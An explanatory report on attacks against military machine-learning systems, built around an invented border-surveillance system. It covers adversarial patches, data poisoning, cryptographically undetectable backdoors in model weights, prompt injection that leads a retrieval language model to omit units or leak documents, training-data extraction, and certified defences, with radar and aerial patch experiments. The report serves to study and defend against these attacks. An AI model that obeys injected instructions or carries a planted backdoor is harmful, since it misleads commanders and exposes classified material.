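# Manipulation and Data Leakage in Military Machine Learning Systems

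## How military learning systems work and how they can be attacked

Armed forces use machine learning to recognise vehicles in imagery, sort intelligence and answer questions from staff officers. These are learned systems, meaning that engineers fit their behaviour to example data instead of writing it out as rules. This makes possible some tasks that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as telling a tank from a lorry in a blurred aerial photograph, but it also creates security problems. An adversary can manipulate a learned system through its inputs, its training data or its weights (the numbers inside it that determine its outputs), and the system can leak sensitive data that people have put into it.

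Militaries already use machine learning systems on a large scale. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said that Maven, an American command-and-control platform made by Palantir, had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Another official credited the platform with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) reports that Russia, China and Israel are also adopting decision-support systems.

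### Training and use

A model is a function f(x; w), where x is an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and w is a very large set of adjustable weights. To train the model, engineers collect many inputs and label each with the right answer y ("lorry", "tank", "empty road"). A loss function measures how far the output f(x; w) is from y, and an algorithm changes w in small steps to lower the average loss over the examples. Engineers then test the model on examples kept out of training and put it to use. The weights then stay fixed until somebody trains the model again.

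The finished file contains only numbers, so an engineer cannot open it and look up the rule for tanks. Most projects do not start from nothing, because it is cheaper to fine-tune a general model that somebody else has trained. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on a smaller, specialised set of data, such as a few thousand labelled drone images. The finished system inherits its weights, and any flaws in them, from whoever trained the original model.

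The learned systems that matter for military work include detectors and decision-support systems. A detector takes an image and returns boxes around the objects in it, each with a label and a confidence score. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) lists object detection in drone video as one of Maven's functions. A decision-support system combines many sources, including detectors, into one picture, and may use that picture to rank targets or suggest actions. Maven as a whole is a decision-support system. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) lists intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps among its feeds, and gives an official figure of about 6 million pages of text a day.

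A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. On its own, it can answer only from what it learned in training. With retrieval, other software first searches a store of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, so the answer can draw on a report written that morning. The Pentagon's GAMECHANGER performs the search step for defence policy documents. Smith (2026) reported in *CDAO to Move GAMECHANGER Policy Search Tool Onto GenAI.mil* that the department is moving it onto GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial language models.

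### Integrity and confidentiality

Security specialists sort harms by what the owner of a system loses. Loss of integrity occurs when someone makes the system give wrong outputs, such as leaving a missile launcher off a map or labelling a school bus as one. Loss of confidentiality occurs when the system reveals data from its training, from documents it can access or from its own weights. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, maps eleven types of attack to these two harms and to loss of availability, where the system becomes too slow or unreliable to use.

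Cryptographic methods can hide training data while a model is being trained. But people who later query the finished model may still extract information about that data, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### From sensor to commander

Lantern is an invented system that a brigade uses to watch a border road. A drone films the road and sends the video by radio to a ground station, where a detector marks vehicles. A decision-support system combines these marks with intercepted radio traffic, satellite pictures, supply records and public posts. A language model answers the staff's questions from stored reports. Finally, a commander looks at a map showing a suspected launcher, with a paragraph of text beside it.

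On the road, the enemy controls what the camera sees and can try an evasion attack, which changes an input, or the scene in front of a sensor, so that a trained model gets it wrong. Whereas training adjusts w to lower the loss on fixed examples, an evasion attack keeps w fixed and adjusts x to raise the loss, usually while keeping the change small or inconspicuous. The attacker can't edit the camera's pixels from the road, so they print the computed pattern and lay it on the vehicle as an adversarial patch, which has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. Detectors are also harder to fool than programs that only name what a picture shows, because the attacker has to defeat several candidate boxes at different scales, as Vassilev and colleagues explain.

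The radio link and the ground station are open to ordinary hacking. An intruder can copy the video, substitute old footage, steal the weights or delete an entry from the map without knowing anything about machine learning. Shaza Arif's *Understanding Adversarial AI* (2025), an article for The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website, lists sensors, communication links and the points where people store and label data among the likely targets. The NIST taxonomy leaves attacks on the underlying computers to conventional cybersecurity, but a brigade has to consider them alongside attacks on the model, because an intruder who can write to Lantern's database has no need to fool its detector.

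An attacker could also have interfered months before the drone took off. A contractor made Lantern's detector by fine-tuning a public model on labelled images. In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters training data to change what the model learns. Crude poisoning lowers overall accuracy, and routine accuracy checks usually reveal it. A backdoor is much harder to notice because it changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a certain marking on a vehicle's roof. The model performs normally without the trigger, so testing it on unmarked vehicles would not reveal the backdoor. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, which in this example means painting the marking on the roof. A dishonest supplier of the public model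 could also build the backdoor into its weights.

Suppose Lantern's engineers also retrain the detector every month on new footage from the border. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume such a loop in their general plan of an AI system. The loop lets the enemy influence the training data without breaking in, because whatever drives past the camera may become one of next month's examples. The real poisoning cases in the NIST taxonomy all exploited continual updating. They include Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in less than 24 hours in 2016, and Google's Gmail spam filter, which attackers tried to mistrain with millions of emails.

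The weakest of the sources that Lantern merges is often public. An adversary can forge posts, documents or images and wait for the system to collect them. This is strictly an evasion attack, because it changes the inputs of a finished model, but writers on military affairs tend to call it poisoning too. As an example of the risk in combining disparate sources, Bresnick and Probasco report that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to both signals intelligence and open sources led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

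The language model adds a weakness that detectors do not have. It receives the officer's question and the retrieved passages as one stream of text, with no separate channel for instructions. In prompt injection, an adversary exploits this by putting instructions in a document or web page, which the model follows as if they came from its user. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes commands typed into a form meant for data. If Lantern's store holds a captured document containing such instructions, the model may leave a unit out of its summary, which is a loss of integrity. If the model can also send messages or fetch web pages, the instructions may cause it to pass other documents to an outsider, which is a loss of confidentiality.

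Data extraction attacks recover training data by questioning the model. Models sometimes store particular training data in retrievable form (memorisation), and a patient user may recover a name or a whole passage. Weaker attacks recover less. Membership inference establishes whether a particular record was in the training set, and property inference estimates an overall feature of that set, such as the share of records of a certain type. Even this limited information can be sensitive in military systems. An enemy who learns that Lantern's training data included photographs of a new, secret vehicle also learns that somebody managed to photograph it.

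A commander cannot tell from the map whether a launcher is missing because of a patch, a backdoor, an edited database or an ordinary mistake by the detector. Explanation methods, which identify the parts of an input or the reasons that led to an output, are an obvious thing to try, but Arif cautions that they make models more transparent without making them more robust.

### What the attacker knows

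How easily an attack succeeds depends largely on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Many real cases fall between the two, such as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its weights. Researchers study the white-box case because it is the worst case, and a defence that survives it should also survive an attacker who knows less.

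Recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade an image classifier, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can make that many queries to a commercial service that is open to anyone, but an enemy army will rarely get a thousand tries at Lantern's detector. The army can instead train a substitute model, compute a white-box attack on it, and use the result against the real system. Attacks often transfer in this way, apparently because models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between their categories.

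An attacker may also turn black-box access into white-box access. Model extraction uses a model's outputs to build a working equivalent, but stealing the weights is more effective because it yields the model itself. If Lantern's detector runs on board the drone, the enemy may be able to recover the weights from a drone that crashes in its territory. The contractor also built the detector from a public model, so the enemy has had a closely related model from the start.

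### Clearances, compartments and secrecy by combination

Armed forces had ways to limit the damage from a leak long before they used machine learning. A clearance is an official finding that a person may handle secrets up to a given level. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, in increasing order of the damage that disclosure would do. To see a document, a cleared person must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their job requires that particular information. A submarine analyst with the highest clearance, for example, is not entitled to read the file on a spy in a foreign ministry. Some material is kept in a compartment, a body of secret information open only to cleared people who need it for their work.

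Computer networks reproduce the coarse part of this arrangement fairly well. When the Marine Corps extended Maven to all its commands in October 2026, it offered accounts "within those domains they have authorized access", according to the message Vincent quotes. Need-to-know restrictions are finer, and software has to enforce them document by document within each network.

Combining harmless items can also produce a secret. A fuel order, a leave roster and a notice about a closed runway may each be unclassified but together reveal which squadron is leaving and on what day. Executive Order 13526, which set the American classification rules in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not, and if that association or relationship itself meets the standard for classification.

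Finding such relationships is the purpose of a decision-support system. Its output can therefore be more sensitive than any of its inputs, and a stolen account that once gave access to a single database may now give access to the combined data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate IT systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. This consolidation helps analysts but removes some of the barriers between data sources. Bresnick and Probasco write that the more data such a system holds, the more useful and the more exposed it is.

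The choice between retrieval and fine-tuning affects how well a system can enforce compartments. With retrieval, the documents stay in their store, and software can check the user's permissions for each document before the language model receives any of it. Fine-tuning on the same documents blends them into one set of weights that serves every user, which leaves no obvious place to check permissions for each document. Retrieval can still leak secrets if the permissions are wrong, and an answer that combines several permitted documents may itself be secret.

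### Kinds of evidence

Some forms of evidence about these risks are stronger than others. A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including attacks that nobody has yet invented, but those assumptions may not hold for, say, a drone camera in the rain. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used learning algorithms lack the information-theoretic security proofs found in cryptography, and that some published proofs instead set limits on what common defences can achieve.

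Researchers test attacks under controlled conditions and often measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. A successful attack shows that the model has the weakness, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the model is secure, because someone may later find a better attack. One team described in the NIST review got round 13 published defences with attacks designed specifically for them. Operational tests are closer to real use because they involve actual equipment, crews and weather, and sometimes a red team, a group of people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. These tests are expensive, so they cover few conditions, and armed forces have good reason to keep the results secret.

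Incidents show how adversaries behave outside the laboratory, which may differ from what researchers expect. In one case from the NIST review, a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of the optimisation common in the academic literature. Such cases don't show how common attacks are, because manipulations that go unnoticed are never recorded. Audits cover the organisation around the model, including who holds accounts, who can read which files and whether anyone reviews the logs, so a unit can pass its audit while running a poisoned detector.

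Expert judgement can address questions on which there is little data, such as how a future enemy would choose among these attacks, but the answers depend on which experts are consulted. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* drew on interviews, a closed workshop in Washington and scenario exercises. It concluded that the vulnerabilities military AI creates differ from existing cyber risks in their consequences, not in kind. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, hold that the statistical nature of learned systems exposes them to attacks that traditional software does not face. This disagreement is largely about words when an attack runs through a network, but the NIST view seems better for a printed pattern on the roof of a lorry, which requires no intrusion into any computer.

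## What mathematical theory says about ruling out manipulation

A printed pattern can mislead a detector without any intrusion into a computer because many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. This is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products (written w·x), and labels the input "tank" if the total is above zero. Suppose an attacker can change each input value by at most ε. If the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε, each change increases the total. The score therefore rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

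A grey photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, each from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the average |w| is 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 100. An ε of 0.02 is about five of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file, a change that is hard to see. It lets the attacker move the score by 0.02 × 100 = 2, although the average pixel contributes only 0.0002. Random noise of the same strength moves the score far less because the contributions of different pixels mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01, the noise typically moves the score by about 0.02, a hundredth as much. A model can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail against an attacker who knows its weights.

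Many deep networks behave almost linearly over a small region, although they are not linear overall. A white-box attacker can therefore run the same attack using the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel instead of w.

### Adversarial training

The obvious response is to train on attacked examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that solve

min over w of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

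Here L is the loss, δ is the attacker's change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size and E is the average over training examples. The attacker solves the inner "max" by finding the permitted change that makes the model most wrong, and the engineer solves the outer "min" by choosing weights that keep even this worst loss low. In practice the training software attacks the current model, adjusts the weights so that the model does better on the attacked images, and repeats. If each attack takes ten steps, training takes roughly ten times as much computation as usual.

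For the linear score, the engineer can solve the attacker's problem exactly. When the right answer is "tank", the worst score an attacker can cause is w·x − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), so training has to keep the score high and the absolute weights small. Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a large deep network. The software finds a bad δ that may not be the worst one, so the finished model has withstood the attacks its trainers used, but there is no proof that it can withstand others. The trainers also have to decide in advance which changes the attacker is allowed to make. Training against faint changes across a whole picture gives no assurance about a bright patch in one corner.

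### Randomised smoothing

An engineer can get an actual proof by adding noise on purpose. In randomised smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, software makes many copies of an image, adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and returns the label that the model gives most often. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If p is above one half, no change shorter than

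R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies.

The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the original image, and an attacker who changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. The winning label covers a fraction p of the cloud. It is most fragile when a flat wall, at right angles to the attacker's direction, separates it from the other labels. That wall stands σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre, so the attacker must move the cloud at least that far before half of it lies on the wrong side. The argument needs no knowledge of the network, which is why it works for models too large to analyse. (Differential privacy, a guarantee about leaks of training records, also relies on added noise, but engineers usually add that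 noise during training.)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. The faint change to 10,000 pixels described above has length √(10,000 × 0.02²) = 2, so the guarantee does not cover it. A patch that changes 3,000 values by 0.5 each has length √(3,000 × 0.5²), or about 27, more than twenty times R.

Adding more noise does not close this gap. Covering the patch at p = 0.99 would take a σ of about 12, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and that would destroy the picture. Raising p also helps little, because engineers have to estimate it by running the model repeatedly. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, they could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is above roughly 0.9999, which gives an R of about 1.9. The underlying problem is that Euclidean length is better suited to measuring faint changes spread over an image than the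 huge changes a patch makes in a small area.

The guarantee is also only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the model mistakes a launcher for a lorry in most noisy copies of the input, smoothing makes that mistake stable.

### Guarantees made for patches

Researchers who work on patches assume that the attacker controls one area up to a certain size and can put anything there, instead of limiting the Euclidean length of the change. Many of their defences use masks. Suppose a picture is 200 pixels square and no patch is more than 20 pixels across. Software blanks out a 50-pixel square, runs the classifier, moves the square and repeats. Six positions across and six down are enough for at least one of the 36 squares to hide the patch completely, wherever it is. The classifier then receives the same input as it would from the clean picture with that square blanked out.

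Now suppose that the classifier labels all 36 masked versions of the clean picture correctly. If an attacker's patch changes the label of the full picture, the version in which a mask hides the patch still gets the correct label. The labels disagree, so the software raises an alarm. This is certified detection, which Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) define in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* as ensuring that the defence detects every harmful patched version of a certified picture. Recovering the correct label requires more than raising an alarm. PatchCleanser, a leading method, certifies a picture only if the classifier is right under every pair of masks, which in this example means 630 pairs as well as the 36 single masks.

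Even the alarm requires 36 additional runs per picture, or 900 a second for video at 25 frames a second. Coverage is a bigger problem for military use. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier certified detection could not certify a picture that the model misclassified, or one whose masked versions received different labels. Their method, HiCert, can certify many of these pictures. But a vehicle in a wide aerial view may be only 20 pixels long, and the classifier cannot identify it when a 50-pixel mask covers it, so distant targets are likely to be among the hardest to certify.

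The guarantee does not hold if the patch is larger than the assumed size. The certificates also apply to clean pictures, so researchers typically report the share of a clean test set that can be certified, but an army receives pictures that may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) addresses certification after deployment for samples that an attacker has already patched.

Most of this work concerns classifiers that give one label per picture. Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025), in *PatchDEMUX*, extended it to several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question and applying PatchCleanser to each. They report "non-trivial robustness" on two standard collections of everyday photographs. A military detector must also draw a box around each object, which is harder still. How well printed patches work against such detectors outdoors has to be measured by experiment.

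### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In all these cases the attacker changes only the input, but Lantern's contractor started from a public model that a stranger had trained. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that such a stranger can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

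Their definition compares an honest trainer, who runs the procedure Train and delivers a classifier h, with a dishonest one, who runs Backdoor and gets a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a nearby x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. Testers, like attackers, can be black-box or white-box.

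The black-box version uses digital signatures, which computers also use to check that a software update came from its maker. The signer signs a message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. Nobody without the private key can forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing many genuine ones. Goldwasser and colleagues build a signature check into the model alongside the ordinary classifier. The check treats most of the input as the message and a small part, such as the least significant digits of some pixels, as a possible signature. On ordinary pictures, the check fails and the model gives the classifier's answer. When the attacker writes a valid signature into those digits, the check succeeds and overrides that answer. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, so it would fit into the lowest bits of 512 pixels without visibly changing the picture.

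Even a tester who can read the weights would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. That tester might still notice the signature-checking mechanism, which this version of the backdoor does not hide. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that intercepting triggered pictures does not help someone make new ones.

Hiding the machinery from a white-box tester is harder, and in 2022 the team managed it only for networks with one hidden layer. One construction uses random Fourier features, in which the model computes

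h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random from a bell curve and fits only the output weights wᵢ to data. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a subtly different distribution, so that adding one secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore of their sum, which flips the answer. The trainer can use the prescribed data and algorithm and tamper only with the random numbers. An audit of the data and training code would therefore miss the tampering unless the auditors also controlled or verified the source of randomness.

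In this version, unlike the signature version, anyone who compares one triggered picture with its original can read off the key, because the secret vector is the same for every input. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) identifies another weakness: an attacker without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. The backdoor stays hidden, but it gives its owner no advantage over an ordinary white-box attacker.

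*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing that someone could plant such a backdoor in the deep networks that armies use. The attacker takes a finished image classifier, adds a faint structured signal to its last layers and covers the signal with random noise. On a standard set of small photographs, the attack success rate was between 93.5% and 99.6%, depending on the network, and accuracy on normal pictures fell by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Three practical backdoor detectors did little better than chance. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model carrying similar noise. It does not cover a tester who has kept a copy of the original weights, and a buyer who knew the original's accuracy might be suspicious of a loss of eight points. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also extends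 the idea to convolutional networks and transformers, the two main designs for image models.

Defenders are in a better position in theory when the attacker can only poison training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who works solely through the labels of planted examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot install a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, attack success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret behind the trigger was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographic. The result assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which a brigade would probably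 obtain only after an attack. It also concerns reconstructing a trigger, not noticing that one exists. Even so, it is a reason to worry more about the source of a model's weights than about the source of its training photographs.

The cameras also offer some protection. An enemy on the road cannot set the lowest bit of 512 chosen pixels by painting a roof, because light, distance and video compression would scramble the signature. Cryptographic triggers seem better suited to files that reach a system intact, such as images or documents it collects from public websites.

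### The hardness assumptions in late 2026

These proofs show that nobody can detect the backdoor if a certain mathematical problem is hard. Nobody has proved that the problems are hard, and in October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a similar assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the logic problem 3SAT. According to Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm takes time that scales roughly like exp(n/√log n) for a problem with n variables. For n = 1,000 that is still around 10¹⁶⁵ steps. The backdoor proofs need only the absence of polynomial-time algorithms, and the new algorithm is far slower than polynomial.

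The signature version requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. This is about the weakest assumption in cryptography, and it still stands. Particular signature schemes are less secure. On 2 December, three American agencies confirmed in a joint statement that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but did not say which, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the agencies as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve standard, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. An attacker planting a backdoor today could choose another scheme, because the construction works with essentially any of them. An attacker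 whose scheme was broken after the backdoor was planted would be worse off, since outsiders could then forge the trigger and expose the backdoor.

The Fourier version relies on lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in regular grids of points with hundreds of dimensions or more. In August 2026 Daniel Simon claimed a fast quantum algorithm for such problems. Three researchers soon showed that the algorithm cannot work and that repairing the analysis would not fix it (*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, 2026).

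On 30 November the AI company Anthropic published a real advance, a quantum algorithm for some structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption faster. The algorithm beats older methods only at key sizes far larger than those in use, and the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the four people who proved the 2022 theorem, told NPR that the result was "very, very theoretical".

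The Fourier backdoor depends on arbitrary rather than structured lattices. A review group of more than twenty cryptographers, whose statement thezvi reproduces, noted that Anthropic had found no improved attack on mainstream cryptosystems built from unstructured lattices. Anthropic's other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, according to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026). If anything, the assumption behind the backdoor looks slightly firmer than before.

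The 2022 team's other white-box construction and the one by Choudhary and colleagues rely on the presumed difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which here means detecting slightly increased variation along one unknown direction that involves only a few of many coordinates. This difficulty would follow from that of finding a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Choudhary and colleagues still treated this as hard in May 2026, and the November papers were about lattices.

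If one of these assumptions proved false, an efficient test for backdoors might exist, but it would not necessarily work everywhere. Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoored network whose weights are statistically almost the same as those of a network without one, so even a tester with unlimited computing power would find little evidence of the backdoor. They need lattice hardness only to show that outsiders cannot exploit it. Their construction requires an unusual network, in which the first layer is a fixed random matrix that greatly compresses the input and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor also works differently, by making the model treat two very different inputs as nearly identical.

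### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that removes backdoors without detecting them. The paper compares this to handwashing, since a surgeon washes her hands without first checking them for bacteria. Two of its authors also worked on the 2022 proof.

The idea comes from 1980s work on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program P adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, we pick a random number u, use P to compute x + u and y − u, and then use P to add the two results, which cancels out u. Each of the three queries looks random, so the chance that at least one answer is wrong is no more than about 45%. Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely. The method works without knowing where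 P goes wrong, and an attacker who corrupted P at one chosen x gains almost nothing, because the procedure rarely queries P at x directly.

Extending this method from addition to learned systems requires a known relation between the right answer for one input and the right answers for random others. Goldwasser and colleagues have such a relation when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, and also for "Fourier-heavy" functions of yes-or-no inputs, a class that includes shallow decision trees. These conditions apply only to the true labels. The maker of the suspect model may have manipulated it in any way, and the defender needs only to query it. The defender gets an answer that is accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, though it may still be wrong for a particular input. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable,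 since the team also shows that no such defence can work for every distribution of data.

A forecast of fuel consumption could plausibly be close to linear. Nobody has shown that "tank or lorry" is close to a low-degree polynomial in the pixels, and it would be surprising if it were. For image detectors, the 2024 result is therefore an argument that manipulation can in principle be removed without being detected, and its authors call their evidence preliminary.

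Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of an input, appears to need fewer conditions than the self-correcting method but removes only some backdoors. The noise would scramble a signature stored in the lowest bits of an image, and the 2022 paper proves that smoothing removes backdoors that depend on changes well below the noise level. But an attacker who knows that level can use larger changes and error-correcting codes to design a trigger that survives the noise. A malicious trainer can also corrupt the model's answers for a chosen image and everything near it, so that the noisy copies all get the same wrong label. The self-correcting method avoids this by querying points spread over the whole range of normal data.

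The assumptions about the attacker also matter. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast their model with one by Christiano and others, in which the attacker chooses the function to learn and the input is random. Their model seems more realistic for a camera over a border road, because the enemy chooses what to drive past it but doesn't determine what a launcher looks like.

### Likelihood and cost in the field

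None of these theorems includes the probability that anyone will attack. The 2022 result would hold even if no supplier had ever planted a backdoor. It gives a brigade good reason not to treat a clean inspection of the weights as proof that the supplier is honest, but it doesn't help the brigade decide whether to spend money next on vetting the contractor, protecting the radio link or paying someone to compare the map with the video.

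The proofs also leave out what an attack costs in money. In them, an attack counts as easy if it takes little computing time, but computing may be the attacker's smallest expense. To use a backdoor against Lantern, the enemy has to get the contractor to choose the tampered model, learn that the army has deployed it, and put a triggered input in front of it at the right moment. Any of these steps could be very expensive or, with one bribed employee, quite cheap. Throwing a tarpaulin over the launcher costs almost nothing, and none of the guarantees above covers it.

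Even the certified radius has no fixed conversion to anything an army could measure on the ground. The same sheet of printed plastic might change 3,000 values in a picture when the drone is low and 30 when it is high, which reduces the length of the change from about 27 to 2.7. Whether the sheet still fools the detector from the greater height depends on the printing, the weather and the camera, and has to be tested by flying the drone.

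## Experiments on fooling target recognition

Most researchers test attacks digitally, by editing stored images and running a recognition model on them, because flying a drone over a printed patch is expensive. Digital tests don't show whether an attacker could cause the same change by putting an object in front of the sensor. The published experiments range from edited radar images to printed patches filmed from the air, and the results get more mixed as the tests get more realistic.

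### Radar images

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. It works at night and through cloud, but its grainy grey images are hard for people to read, so its users have a strong reason to let software pick out targets.

In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) attacked eight networks trained on MSTAR, a public DARPA dataset of radar images showing ten types of vehicle. Before the attack, every network classified more than 96% of the test images correctly. The attack warps the image instead of adding a pattern to it. It lays a three-by-three grid of points over the image and shifts each point in the direction that most raises the model's loss. It can move the central point, where the vehicle is, only slightly, but can move the eight surrounding points further. The networks then misclassified an average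 of 78.6% of the images they had previously classified correctly, with a range from 70.6% to 85.9%.

This was a white-box attack, since the team computed and tested each distortion on the same network. The team argues that the networks rely too heavily on the ground around the vehicles. If so, the data set may explain part of the success rate, and networks trained on vehicles in more varied surroundings might resist the attack better.

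Three of the same researchers, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), also attacked a ship detector in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* by subtracting a computed pattern from the brightness of each ship. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100% that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that are not there. With white-box access, the attack lowered average precision on 100 test images from 97.9% to 37.2%. The share of missed ships rose from 4.0% to 41.3%, and false alarms rose from about one in every 23 images to one per image.

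The best rival patch only lowered average precision to 64.0%, but the comparison was uneven. The team used the ground-truth labels to place its own patch exactly on the ships, and placed the rival patches at random. It also did not test dimming the ships evenly by the same amount, which would presumably make them harder to detect too. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of its patch's effect came from the computed pattern.

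Neither attack has been carried out physically. The team suggests that jamming could produce the ship patch. A transmitter would send a signal that the radar would combine with the ship's real echo, making the ship appear fainter in the final image. The team says a physical version of the bending attack "remains challenging".

Corner reflectors would be simpler. These are sets of metal plates at right angles that send a radar pulse back the way it came and so appear as bright points. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated an attacker who places reflectors on and around a vehicle. Earlier simulations assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction. This one searched for arrangements that work from many directions, and four reflectors fooled one network 69.1% of the time, again with white-box access. According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has physically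 demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system.

They also doubt that such attacks need to be subtle, because a person who struggles to read a radar image may not notice a few odd bright spots. Zhang's group worked hard to keep its changes inconspicuous, which matters only if a trained analyst looks at the image.

None of the experiments described here used infrared. A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so two colours of ink at the same temperature look much alike in its images. An attacker would need materials that differ in temperature or in how strongly they radiate to make a pattern that shows up on such a camera. The success rate of an attack that edits infrared images digitally would therefore be poor evidence of what someone could physically build.

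### Patches on aircraft and the need for a control

Patches for ordinary cameras are much easier to make, since a large-format printer is enough. The early work had a military purpose. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander et al., 2020) studied patches as a way to hide aircraft that are too big to cover quickly with nets. The team came from the Dutch research organisation TNO, the Dutch defence ministry and several universities. They computed patches against YOLOv2, from the popular YOLO family of fast detectors, and pasted them digitally onto aircraft in satellite and aerial images.

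The larger patch covered 4% of the box around the aircraft and cut average precision from 100% to 5.6%. The starting value was 100% because the team counted the detector's own results on clean images as the right answers. A patch of random coloured noise of the same size cut average precision to 52.3%, so about half of the damage came from putting any patch there at all. A smaller patch, covering 1% of the box, is better evidence for the attack because the noise version left average precision at 94.0%, while the computed version cut it to 37.8%.

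The noise patch is a control that matches the computed patch in size and position but lacks its pattern. Anything laid on an aircraft covers some of the features a detector uses, so without the control, researchers would credit the pattern with an effect that a plain tarpaulin could have. If a tarpaulin works as well as the computed patch, the defender has an ordinary camouflage problem and should train the detector on partly covered vehicles. If only the computed pattern works, the attacker needs the model or a similar one, and keeping the weights secret becomes more valuable.

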